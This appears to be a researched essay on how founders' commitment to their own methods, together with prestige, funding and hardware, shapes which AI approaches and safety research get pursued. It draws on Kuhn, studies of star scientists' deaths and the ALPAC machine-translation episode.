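# How founders' loyalty to their own methods shapes which AI approaches, and which risks, get explored

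## What are the competing approaches to AI, and what is loyalty to one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that deals with building machines to do things people need intelligence to do, such as reasoning, recognising a face or holding a conversation. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about how to build them. An approach to AI is a shared way of building these machines, with its own methods, tools and measures of success. The people who establish an approach often work on it for the rest of their careers, and many also train students, review papers and run laboratories. Their commitment may therefore affect which approaches other researchers try and which risks those researchers prepare for.

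### Symbolic AI, neural networks and large language models

Two approaches, symbolic AI and connectionism (the older name for work on neural networks), have dominated the field since it began at Dartmouth College in the 1950s, according to *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025).

In symbolic AI, people write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, draws conclusions from them. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) gives a medical example, a rule linking excess bilirubin (a pigment in the blood) to high pallor. When a patient was unusually pale, the engine retrieved the rule and proposed excess bilirubin as a possible cause. From the late 1960s to the late 1980s, such "expert systems" diagnosed blood diseases, configured computers and helped prospect for minerals. But somebody had to extract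 every rule from a human expert, which could take years or decades, and the larger systems became brittle.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight. It learns from examples rather than from rules that someone writes. Engineers show it the examples, score its output with a formula, shift every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeat this an enormous number of times. "Deep learning" means doing this with many layers of units. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep neural networks. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), they trace the split between symbolic AI and neural networks to a disagreement about what intelligence essentially is. Symbolic researchers took it to be step-by-step reasoning, while neural network researchers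 took it to be learning useful internal descriptions from data. For example, a trained network turns each word into a long list of numbers. If the lists for "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are very similar, the network will treat the two words in much the same way, though nobody told it that both are weekdays.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next or missing piece in huge amounts of text and other data, and each error leads to a small change in its weights. Good predictions require a lot of knowledge about the world, and the network acquires some of it as a by-product. Developers then train the network further to answer questions or carry out tasks instead of merely continuing a text. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story about an international expert assessment,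 attributes recent improvements increasingly to this later stage.

Much of the later stage is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Reinforcement learning is also an approach in its own right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind safety plan, cites the programs that surpassed human players at the board game go by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves. The first learned partly from human games, and later ones learned only by playing against themselves.

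The weakness of reinforcement learning, which Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe in terms of information, is that each reward carries only a few bits. A system that learns from rewards alone therefore needs a very large number of attempts. A label that picks out one of *N* categories also carries little information, on average at most log₂ *N* bits, or ten bits for 1,024 categories. Sound, images and video carry far more, which is a large part of the case for learning to predict data first and learning from rewards afterwards.

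The number of approaches to AI depends on how broadly each is defined. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton count two. Dhar counts four in succession: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and general pretrained models. Shah and colleagues use the broadest definition, describing the "current paradigm" as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn both into abilities, and inventing more efficient algorithms. That definition covers both an LLM and a Go program. The choice of definition matters a great deal for any claim that AI research has become narrow, because under the broadest one nearly everyone is already taking the same approach. LLMs have their own training recipe, tools and tests, which is reason enough to treat them as a separate approach within deep learning.

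### Kuhn's paradigms and the engineer's toolset

AI researchers often call their approaches "paradigms", a word they took from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used it for achievements impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival schools, and open-ended enough to leave those followers many problems to solve. His example was electricity, which in the early eighteenth century had almost as many theories as important experimenters. Then Benjamin Franklin explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, and the next generation of electricians largely agreed on which experiments were worth performing.

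The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists new puzzles, ways of attacking them, and a standard for judging the answers as the three things scientists get from such a model achievement. Paradigms are hard to compare because each brings its own standard. Many of Newton's contemporaries objected that his gravity acted at a distance with no underlying mechanism. Once physicists had accepted the theory, they stopped objecting, and when Coulomb proposed a law of electrical attraction with the same mathematical form, the resemblance counted in its favour.

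Engineers usually use "paradigm" in a plainer sense, to mean a set of tools for building things. This sense fits the field well. Dhar recalls that Herbert Simon, one of its pioneers, called AI a "science of the artificial", whose practitioners pursue a goal, whereas physicists describe a world that already exists. People can compare how well two toolsets do the same job, so disputes in AI ought to be easier to settle than a dispute about the nature of space. Even among philosophers, the two senses are closer than they look. Margaret Masterman (1970), in *The Nature of a Paradigm*, complained that Kuhn defined the term in multiple ways, and concluded that a paradigm is fundamentally a device for solving puzzles rather than a view of the world.

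*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) argues that AI had no paradigm in the strict sense. On its account, AI researchers ran mutually incompatible programmes, and with no common framework to constrain them, they were free to define their questions as the ones their own methods could attack. The claim that the field lacks a common framework fits less well now that a large part of it trains the same general kind of network. The claim about how researchers define their questions has held up better, because people who choose an approach tend to choose a test along with it. Dhar notes that builders of expert systems thought a machine intelligent if it performed at the level of a human expert, whereas machine learning researchers looked for accurate prediction. In practice, an approach includes both a set of tools and a standard for judging success, and people can agree on the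 results while still disagreeing about the standard.

### Founders and their channels of influence

A founder is either a researcher whose work or standing established an approach, or a person who leads a laboratory built around one. Some people are both. A researcher's followers can leave, and other researchers can ignore the approach. LeCun and his collaborators spent many years developing convolutional networks, a design that suits images, but researchers elsewhere were free to work on something else. The leader of a laboratory can pay hundreds of people to work on an idea that most of them would not have chosen.

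Either kind of founder can steer others through several channels, of which teaching students is probably the oldest. A supervisor passes on problems, techniques and a sense of what counts as good work. Kuhn thought scientific training was narrower and more rigid than any other, "except perhaps in orthodox theology", and that it prepared people very well to work within a tradition but poorly to find a new one. A founder can also run out of students. Franklin wrote that the Abbé Nollet, the most influential electrical researcher in continental Europe in his day, lived to see himself the last of his sect apart from a single disciple.

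Peer review is another channel. Kuhn recounts that Lord Rayleigh, by then a famous physicist, submitted a paper on electrodynamics to the British Association, but somebody accidentally left his name off. The reviewers rejected it as the work of a crank, then accepted it with profuse apologies when they learned he had written it. One anecdote proves little about how often this happens, but it isolates the effect of Rayleigh's name, since the paper was the same both times.

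Funding and hiring have a more direct effect. Senior academics sit on grant panels and appointment committees, while company founders raise money from investors and decide whom to employ. In AI, access to computing power now also influences which ideas get tested. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and that the cost of training leading systems rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. A researcher with an unorthodox idea but without that much computing power may never find out whether it works at scale.

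The last channel is deterrence. A newcomer who expects to lose every argument with an eminent figure may pick another subject, even if that figure does nothing and is unaware of it. Because deterrence leaves no rejected paper or refused grant as evidence, economists have looked for it indirectly, by studying what happens to a field after one of its leading researchers dies.

Much of what looks like a founder's influence may be the ordinary advantage of an established method. Shah and colleagues argue that the current paradigm has a "first mover advantage" in money and skills over any rival. Developers have spent huge sums on equipment for the present methods and would strand it by switching. Universities and companies have also trained a workforce in these methods. Coursera, an online teaching company, recorded 6.8 million enrolments in its AI courses in 2023. Rising costs increase the reward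 for finding something cheaper, but Shah and colleagues expect the great majority of investment to stay where it is. These pressures can keep a field narrow without a stubborn founder, so a narrow field is weak evidence that founders narrowed it. Kuhn allowed that an innovator's nationality or reputation could sometimes matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, he thought the deciding factors almost always lie inside the science, above all in how many puzzles each side can solve.

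### Loyalty and justified confidence

Loyalty is continued commitment to one's own approach beyond what colleagues think the evidence warrants. Colleagues can be wrong, so a loyal person isn't necessarily mistaken. Justified confidence is commitment that the evidence does support. The two are distinct in principle but very hard to tell apart during a dispute, and Kuhn's history explains why.

Joseph Priestley, for example, never accepted the oxygen theory of burning and went on defending phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. For a long time he had good arguments. The burning of hydrogen was strong evidence for phlogiston until chemists discovered what water is made of, and Antoine Lavoisier's new oxygen theory could not account for the many gases that chemists were then discovering. People who adopted new theories early had no better evidence. Copernicus predicted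 the positions of the planets hardly more accurately than Ptolemy had, and Kuhn thought the astronomers who followed Copernicus did so on faith. Kuhn argued that there would have been very few scientific revolutions if hard-headed people had judged every new theory from the start on its record of solving problems.

The veteran who will not leave an old approach and the convert who joins a new one too soon are both betting that their approach will solve problems that neither side has yet solved. Kuhn argued that lifelong resistance to a new approach does not violate scientific standards. He thought it comes from confidence that the old approach will eventually succeed, and that without such confidence nobody would do the patient, detailed work that makes up most of science. He granted that a historian can find people, such as Priestley, who were unreasonable to resist for as long as they did,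 but he held that the historian cannot find a point at which resistance became illogical.

People can also agree on the facts and weigh them differently. In a joint interview with Communications of the ACM, Hinton said that neural networks work and improve automatically with more data and a faster computer. LeCun agreed that the basic idea of deep learning would last, but was frustrated when people asked whether scaling up current methods would be enough. "We need new paradigms," he said. The two had shared a prize for the same body of work, so ignorance of the evidence can hardly explain their disagreement.

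Hindsight makes the problem look easier than it was. Kuhn observed that the winners of a scientific revolution shape how later scientists learn its history, which then seems to lead straight to the present. Textbooks tend to leave out researchers who persisted and turned out wrong, while those who turned out right are remembered as visionaries, so famous cases of vindicated stubbornness are a biased sample. Some weaker signs are available beforehand, such as whether a researcher has said what result would change their mind, and whether people with nothing invested in the approach share their optimism. But these are checks on how a person reasons, and people sometimes hold a correct idea for poor reasons.

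### Why safety research has a stake in this

Safety research is technical work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that a highly capable AI might threaten humanity's survival, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned this concern into a research programme. The paper named five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended task), supervision of systems whose work is hard to check, safe exploration, and reliability in conditions unlike those of training. One large branch of safety research is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Another is interpretability, which means examining the inside of a trained network to work out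 what it is computing.

Two of the five problems, reward hacking and safe exploration, take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning. Researchers naturally describe dangers in the terms their tools provide, but Kuhn warned in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that a paradigm can insulate scientists from socially important problems that they can't state with its tools. Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will continue, partly because nobody can plan without some picture of how developers will build AI. They acknowledge that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if another paradigm replaced it.

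The first question is whether founders' loyalty and standing narrow the range of approaches that other people try. The second is whether a narrow range leaves safety research unprepared if the first dangerous systems come from an approach that few safety researchers have studied. The second question would still need an answer if founders had little influence, because money and machinery can also narrow a field.

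## Do eminent scientists steer their fields?

Max Planck, the physicist who pioneered quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, rather than by convincing those opponents. Planck's principle, as scholars call this, combines the claim that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a new theory with the claim that they hold other people back as well. Either claim could be true without the other. The second matters more for the range of approaches in a field, because a scientist's resistance to new theories narrows other people's research only if that scientist has influence over them.

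Tests of the claim that older scientists are slower to accept new ideas have found little support for it, according to *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), which cites Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978), Gorham (1991) and Levin, Stephan and Walker (1995). *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) cites historical work showing that senior geologists accepted plate tectonics faster than their juniors did, perhaps because they had broader experience or less to lose.

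Azoulay and colleagues tested the claim about power in ordinary biomedical research rather than in scientific revolutions. They suggest that a scientist's standing can affect the outcome more in ordinary research, where everyone accepts the same basic framework and many ideas compete for attention. Revolutions are rare, and once one arrives, the evidence is usually so strong that scientists have a lot to lose by resisting it.

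### What happens to a subfield when its star dies

Because deterrence leaves little evidence, Azoulay and colleagues studied what changed after leading scientists died. Their sample was 12,935 elite academic life scientists, about 5 percent of the relevant workforce, chosen for large grants, heavy citation, patents, membership of a national academy or awards for early promise. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants, at a median age of 61. At least 185 died suddenly, which matters because a scientist who expects to die can arrange for a successor.

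The economists next defined each star's field by the content of its papers. They could not use citations or co-authorship, because those were among the things they wanted to measure. For example, Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, was the last author of 12 papers in his final five years. (In the life sciences the last author is normally the head of the laboratory.) For each of the 12, they searched PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, for other papers with similar subject keywords, titles and abstracts. A 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores had 72 similar papers, and together they made up one subfield. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields. These were small, with a median of 58 papers by the year of the star's death, and most overlapped very little.

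The economists also needed a comparison for each subfield. For the yeast paper, they searched the same journal in the same year for papers whose last author was a star who had not died. They kept those with similar numbers of authors and citations and a star within five years of Herskowitz's age. Ten papers remained, including one about how the hepatitis C virus behaves in the body. Repeating this for every subfield gave them 31,142 controls. Publication in the two groups had followed similar paths up to the deaths, although the matching did not guarantee this.

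Economists call this design difference-in-differences: they take the change in the subfields that lost a star and compare it with the change in the controls over the same years. The equation for the expected number of papers in a subfield in a given year is

papers = exp[β₀ + β₁ × After + β₂ × After × Treated + *f*(age) + δ + γ]

"After" switches from 0 to 1 the year after the death, and each control subfield uses the death date of the star it is matched with. "Treated" is 1 if the subfield lost its star. The term δ accounts for anything that affected all of these subfields in a particular year, such as the general growth in publishing. The term γ accounts for anything permanent about a subfield, and *f*(age) accounts for how subfields grow, peak and fade. The remaining term, β₂, is the effect of losing the star. Suppose that output in the control subfields fell from 10 papers a year to 8,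 while output in the treated ones fell from 10 to 8.7. The treated subfields would have shrunk, but β₂ would show a gain of about 9 percent, since 8.7 divided by 8 is roughly 1.09. The gains in this study are of that kind, because activity declined in both groups but more slowly where a star had died.

Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the controls, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Both figures exclude the star's own papers. Co-authors had written only about 11 percent of the papers in a typical subfield, so the total rose by 5.2 percent. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, followed the same pattern. The effects grew steadily over the years after the death, so a brief disruption is an unlikely explanation.

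An extra 8.6 percent would matter little if the additional papers were poor. Azoulay and colleagues sorted all papers by people outside the star's circle by how often other papers eventually cited them, compared with other biomedical papers from the same year.

| Citation rank of the paper | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Second quarter | +1% (not distinguishable from zero) |
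| Third quarter | +3% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

Outsiders wrote most of the additional papers. Few were beginners or the star's rivals within the subfield. They worked on the subfield's central questions, but they cited newer papers and drew on literature from outside it. The number of papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield rose by about 14 percent, while the number that did cite such work did not rise. Using a citation-based measure of disruption, Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers changed the subfield's direction in many small ways but did not overturn its beliefs.

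Azoulay and colleagues also found that the newcomers published no more in total than they would have otherwise. They moved work into the dead star scientist's subfield from other subfields. Whether the world gained depends on the value of the projects they dropped, which nobody has measured. In the working-paper version, first issued in 2015, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", but they thought it quite unlikely that stars were bad for science overall. Many of the newcomers later became stars.

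*Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) reuses the same subfields for a different purpose, so it is not an independent replication.

### Reputation, money and loyal followers

Very few of the stars held an official role that would have let them reject outsiders' papers or grant applications. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and only three edited a journal. Leaving those six out of the analysis hardly changes the results.

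Azoulay and colleagues think that the star's reputation was enough to deter outsiders. If so, the deaths of the most eminent stars should be followed by the largest influx. When they split the stars at the median of grant funding, outsiders' papers rose after a star's death by about 18 percent in the subfields of the better-funded half and by 1 percent in the others. When they split the stars by citations, the increases were 13 percent and 4 percent, and two further measures of eminence showed differences in the same direction. Judging by the published margins of error, however, only the gap for funding is clearly larger than chance would produce. These comparisons are also weaker evidence than the main result, because subfields with very eminent stars differ from other subfields in many ways.

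Ordinary competition, rather than deterrence, could also explain why outsiders stayed away. A large laboratory works through the best problems in its area quickly, so outsiders may have expected the star to get there first. When the laboratory closes, those problems become available to others. The newcomers drew on a different literature, which counts somewhat against this explanation, since people who were merely picking up unfinished work would probably have cited that work. The data cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both predict more entry where the star was more productive.

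After a star scientist dies, the researchers who remain in the subfield seem to affect how many outsiders enter it. Within the subfields of the more highly cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 22 percent where the existing papers were relatively spread out in subject, but by 7 percent where they were tightly clustered. Entry was also weaker where researchers in the subfield mostly wrote papers with one another. Where an unusually large number of the star's co-authors had sat on NIH grant panels, there was no detectable rise in outsiders' papers, compared with a rise of about 14 percent elsewhere. Many of these differences are not statistically significant on their own, but all are in the direction expected from gatekeeping. The former co-authors might have deliberately defended the star's ideas, or they might just have taken up most of the funding.

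*Don't follow the leader* (2023) reports that superstars' own papers were highly novel, and that the people they inspired drew on a wider range of concepts than other researchers did. But those closest to a superstar showed the lowest potential for innovation, even though they earned more citations when working with the superstar. This is a correlation, and people who prefer to extend someone else's ideas may choose to work near a superstar.

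None of this work measures scientists' loyalty to their own methods. Azoulay and colleagues did not record whether stars clung to old methods or kept changing them with the evidence, and their explanation fits both cases equally well. A star who welcomed newcomers could still deter them. The study therefore supports the claim that a star's standing narrows a subfield, but it does not show whether stubbornness plays a part.

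### Is it age, or staying in one place?

In the study of star deaths, the stars who died younger account for most of the effect, and the estimate for the older ones is small and imprecise. The result should have been the reverse if the main obstacle were elderly scientists defending outdated ideas, which is how most people picture Planck's obstructive scientist. A star in mid-career, with a large laboratory and many productive years ahead, may discourage competitors more than an older one does.

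Research on ageing itself took up much of 2026, and nearly all of it relies on one measure, the disruption index. The index is high if later papers cite a paper without also citing the older work that it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. The formula is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, *b* the number that cite both it and its references, and *c* the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite it alone, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the older work, *D* is 0.4.

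Cui, Lin, Wu and Evans (Science, 2026) applied this measure to 12.5 million researchers active between 1960 and 2020. According to the Jerusalem Post, they found that scientists are most likely to produce disruptive work early in their careers, and that the papers scientists cite get about one month older with each year of their career, or more than three years older over forty years. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, calls this a "nostalgia effect" and says it influences scientific progress across whole fields and even nations.

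In the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, Evans compares scientists to ageing musicians whose fans only want to hear the old hits. On this view, colleagues who keep asking a famous researcher for more of the same are partly responsible for that researcher's loyalty to old methods. That loyalty would also be harder to change, since colleagues would still want the same work even if the researcher wanted to move on.

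In October 2026 a different team reported in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that age also has an advantage, after studying about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than forty years. According to Wang (王, 2026), in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, a Chinese news report on the work, the team identified highly disruptive papers and then checked whether later research had displaced them in turn. As their careers went on, scientists became less likely to publish a highly disruptive paper, but their chance of publishing one that remained disruptive rose from about 1 percent at the start to about 2.2 percent after forty years. Physics World's *Experienced scientists produce more persistently disruptive research, finds study* (2026) presented this as challenging the idea that scientists become less innovative with age.

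The researchers' explanation is that senior scientists have easier access to citations, press coverage and grants, which help to keep their papers prominent. If so, some of the rise to 2.2 percent reflects standing rather than better ideas. Outside experts whom Wang quotes similarly said that survival in a network of citations isn't the same as lasting intellectual influence, and that a young researcher with a bold idea may invite a senior one to sign the paper for tactical reasons. The sample also contains only people who stayed in research for over forty years, so it provides little evidence about those who gave up or were pushed out.

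Scientists' chances of producing disruptive work seem to depend on how readily they enter new fields, as well as how long they have been working. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how quickly scientists add new fields as they publish. The number of fields a scientist has worked in grows roughly as the number of papers to the power β, and a high β marks a generalist. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and philosophy as well as AI, scores 0.72, while a physicist who stayed in a narrow area scores 0.23. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years, disruptive work became rarer with age in every group, but generalists late in their careers produced it about as often as specialists who were just starting. Generalists were also less likely to keep citing the papers they had read in training.

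Generalists published substantially fewer papers a year, which may help explain why their share among new scientists declined over the twentieth century. Lin and colleagues also found that students tend to resemble their supervisors in β, which is some of the best evidence that supervisors pass on a working style as well as a subject. They couldn't tell how much of the resemblance comes from students choosing supervisors like themselves.

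Much of this evidence relies on the disruption index, which critics doubt measures innovation (*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, 2026). *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examines the finding about ageing scientists with several other citation indices and calls for re-evaluating earlier evidence on what makes scientists innovative. The result on older references is more robust because it depends only on the dates of the papers cited. But citing older papers is weak evidence of closed-mindedness, since it may only mean that someone has read more of them.

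### Prestige, hiring and crowded fields

Universities differ in prestige, as individual scientists do. In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) studied how research topics spread among the 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. Faculty hiring in the field is very unequal. Just 18 departments had trained half of the 5,032 professors in the data, and only 12 percent worked somewhere more prestigious than where they had trained.

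Morgan and colleagues examined whether departments began working on five topics, including deep learning and quantum computing, by hiring someone who already worked on them or because an existing professor took them up. Of the 241 cases they found of a department adopting a topic, 88 (37 percent) came through hiring. In four-fifths of those 88, the new professor had moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. Because some hires would match a topic by chance, they shuffled paper titles at random among professors and counted again. The real share of adoptions through hiring was well above the shuffled share for four topics, but almost identical for deep learning, at 35 percent compared with 34 percent after shuffling.

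This exception is the result most relevant to AI. Deep learning seems to have spread mainly because existing professors took it up, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that departments had to wait for a new generation. Morgan and colleagues suggest it may simply have been a very good idea, and note that their method may have missed some hires.

Their better-known claim, that ideas from prestigious universities spread further than equally good ideas from elsewhere, comes from a simulation. They modeled ideas as infections spreading between departments along hiring routes, with a fixed probability of transmission representing each idea's quality. Prestige helped mediocre ideas most, while very good ones spread from almost anywhere except the lowest-ranked departments. On their fitted curve, an idea from a department in the fifth decile of the ranking has to be over six times as transmissible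 as one from the top decile to reach as many departments. That figure depends on their assumption that an idea's quality is unrelated to where it comes from.

A field may also become rigid simply because it is large. Chu and Evans (2021), quoted in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024), argued that a field can stagnate when it publishes too many papers a year. Reviewers and readers then lack the attention to grasp unfamiliar ideas, so promising ones get lost even if no eminent scientist blocks them. AI research now produces an enormous number of papers, so anyone who blames its founders for a lack of variety has to show that the volume of papers wouldn't have had the same effect.

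### Does the result extend to AI?

Bao and colleagues have come closest to a direct test. They followed 5,359 researchers who had published at one of the two leading machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, between 2003 and 2012. Late in 2012, a neural network called AlexNet decisively won an image recognition contest, and over the next decade deep learning displaced the statistical methods that most of these researchers had built their careers on. Bao and colleagues used a language-processing model to score how closely each researcher's papers in a given year resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100, and called this score persistence.

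Researchers who scored ten points higher on persistence published about 0.28 more papers a year after 2013, but ranked about 1.8 percentile places lower in citations. The citation gap was close to zero until 2015 and then grew until 2022, so researchers who stuck with older methods would have seen no sign of it in the citation counts for the first three years. Work on fading topics accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. However, when Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent researchers had only slightly less impact, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

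They also conclude that previously successful researchers adapted more slowly. Their figures support this for researchers who published a lot, but barely for those who were highly cited. One extra paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence, while a rise of fifty percentile places in citations was associated with less than one point. The calculation compares each researcher with themselves in other years, so it cannot show how eminent researchers as a group differed from obscure ones. Age had no clear effect. The researchers' impact did not decline as they got older, and they published slightly more.

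Bao and colleagues conclude from this that machine learning differed from biomedicine, where outsiders came in after a star had died. In machine learning, newcomers found openings while the established researchers were still there, because the change of method had reduced the value of what they knew. The established researchers' standing apparently could not protect the old approach once the new one was winning, which agrees with the older tests of Planck's principle. This doesn't show how much earlier deep learning might have won if the leading figures of the 2000s had been more sympathetic to it.

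The difference in scale is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the biomedical result to AI. In the study of star scientists' deaths, a subfield is a few dozen papers on a topic such as spore formation in yeast, and the outsiders who entered it shared the framework of the people already there. An approach to AI may involve tens of thousands of researchers with their own tools and tests. One person could plausibly dominate a few dozen papers, but it is much less plausible that one person's reputation deters entry to a field that large, except perhaps in a specialised part of it.

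Azoulay and colleagues also warn that where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, the rules for access to it will probably favour insiders after a leader is gone. They give particle physics as an example, and training the largest AI systems also requires such equipment. They compared subfields that rely on large clinical trials, the most capital-intensive part of medicine, with other subfields and found effects of similar size. But the clinical-trial subfields made up only a tenth of the sample, too few for a firm estimate, and clinical trials are an imperfect guide to research that depends on data centres.

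The study of academic biologists also leaves open whether its findings apply to industrial research, where market signals guide the choice of method. In an AI company, the founder's control over staff and computers is a much more direct form of influence than reputation, and the study could not have measured it.

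## Did founders' convictions decide which approaches AI pursued?

AI has had too few major approaches for a statistical study like the one of star biologists, so the evidence about their founders has to come from history. Four episodes each test a different claim. Many people in the field believe that John Pierce, an eminent engineer, stopped the funding of machine translation and speech recognition, and that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert ended early research on neural networks with a book. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio are credited with keeping that research going until the networks worked. Douglas Lenat spent nearly forty years on a symbolic system called Cyc, and his career is a test of whether persistence is enough to make an approach succeed.

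### What else could explain the outcomes

Nobody can rerun these histories without the founder, so the next best check is to ask whether something else would have produced the same result. There are three main candidates.

Another possible explanation is hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available machines and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. An ordinary processor (CPU) can follow almost any set of instructions, but works through them largely in sequence and fetches data through a single narrow channel. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do side by side. Manufacturers developed GPUs for video games and films, and researchers only began training networks on them in the 2000s. Software can also favour one approach. Until the mid-1990s,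 teachers expected AI students to know LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handle logical expressions well but make neural networks cumbersome to write.

A founder can rarely fix this kind of mismatch. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he struggled to make parts precisely enough, and other people rediscovered his main ideas a century later. According to Hooker, a new generation of chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so most researchers have to use the hardware that already exists.

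The second candidate is the growth of computing power. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, says that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. In the pattern he describes, researchers build what they know into a system. This helps at first and they find it satisfying, but progress levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses search or learning on a much larger scale. In 1997, for example, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Most computer chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and they took the result badly.

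Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because computing power hardly seems to change during a single project. If it doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold over a three-year project but about a thousandfold over twenty years. Sutton grants that researchers have "psychological commitments" to one approach or another, but thinks these commitments waste time without changing which approach wins.

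Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, so his lesson favours the methods he has spent his career on. It also does little to help anyone choose between learning methods. A funder who accepted it in 2005 would have known to avoid handwritten rules, but would still have had to guess whether neural networks or some other statistical technique would make the best use of faster computers. Hooker's explanation is more specific because it depends on what kind of computation the hardware runs efficiently, as well as how much is available.

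The third candidate is the judgement of funders, who have their own needs and budgets and may stop paying for work that disappoints them, whatever an eminent critic says.

### John Pierce and machine translation

The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency funded research on machine translation for about a decade. In October 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under Pierce, of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee published its report in November 1966. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC*, a history of the episode, that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and made an interest in the subject "almost shameful".

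The committee asked only whether American scientists and officials needed machines to read Russian documents. It found plenty of human translators. One agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. People had to correct the output of the Air Force's translation system, and the whole process took 109 days, while outside contractors took at least 65. Uncorrected machine output took about twice as long to read as a good human translation. Counting that time, the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

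Hutchins thinks the committee was right that the translations were poor, but he faults it for comparing the output of general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, with sentences from a 1954 demonstration built to handle only those sentences. He also doubts the committee's figure of $20 million in government spending, some of which probably went on computer equipment. He estimates spending on American machine translation research at $12–13 million.

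The report seems to reflect the whole committee's view, not just Pierce's. The other members included two former machine translation researchers who had lost faith in it, an AI researcher, a psychologist and a linguist. In a covering letter printed in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), Pierce wrote that the evidence "led us all to the same conclusions". The Academy feared that the report might end support for computational linguistics, the wider study of language with computers, so Pierce recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on the field at four or five centres.

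The dates also weaken the case against Pierce. Government-funded projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown University, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received nothing after 1963. Projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas outlived the report, lasting until 1972 and 1975 respectively. Lehmann, who ran the Texas project, recalls in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that funding was "abruptly cut off" after the recommendations of a committee led by a "non-linguist", but he acknowledges that some support continued.

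If Pierce had declined to serve, the agencies would probably still have reduced their spending. They had already asked for a review, and several projects were ending before the committee first met. The report better explains how long the gap lasted. Researchers in Europe and Japan made progress during those years without better computers, so hardware cannot explain the two-decade American pause. Those researchers also had more reason to continue, because the committee had considered only translation from Russian for American readers and ignored the needs of international business.

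Pierce's 1969 letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America, "Whither Speech Recognition?", is a cleaner test because he wrote it alone. In the abstract, which IEEE's *Speech Rec* (2021) reproduces, he wrote that the field had glamour and ample funds but that "results have been less glamorous." Furui (2015) summarises the argument in a Japanese retrospective also titled *Whither Speech Recognition?*. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, because listeners hear only part of what people say and supply the rest from memory. Pierce concluded that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, and he called the existing research a deception and a waste of money.

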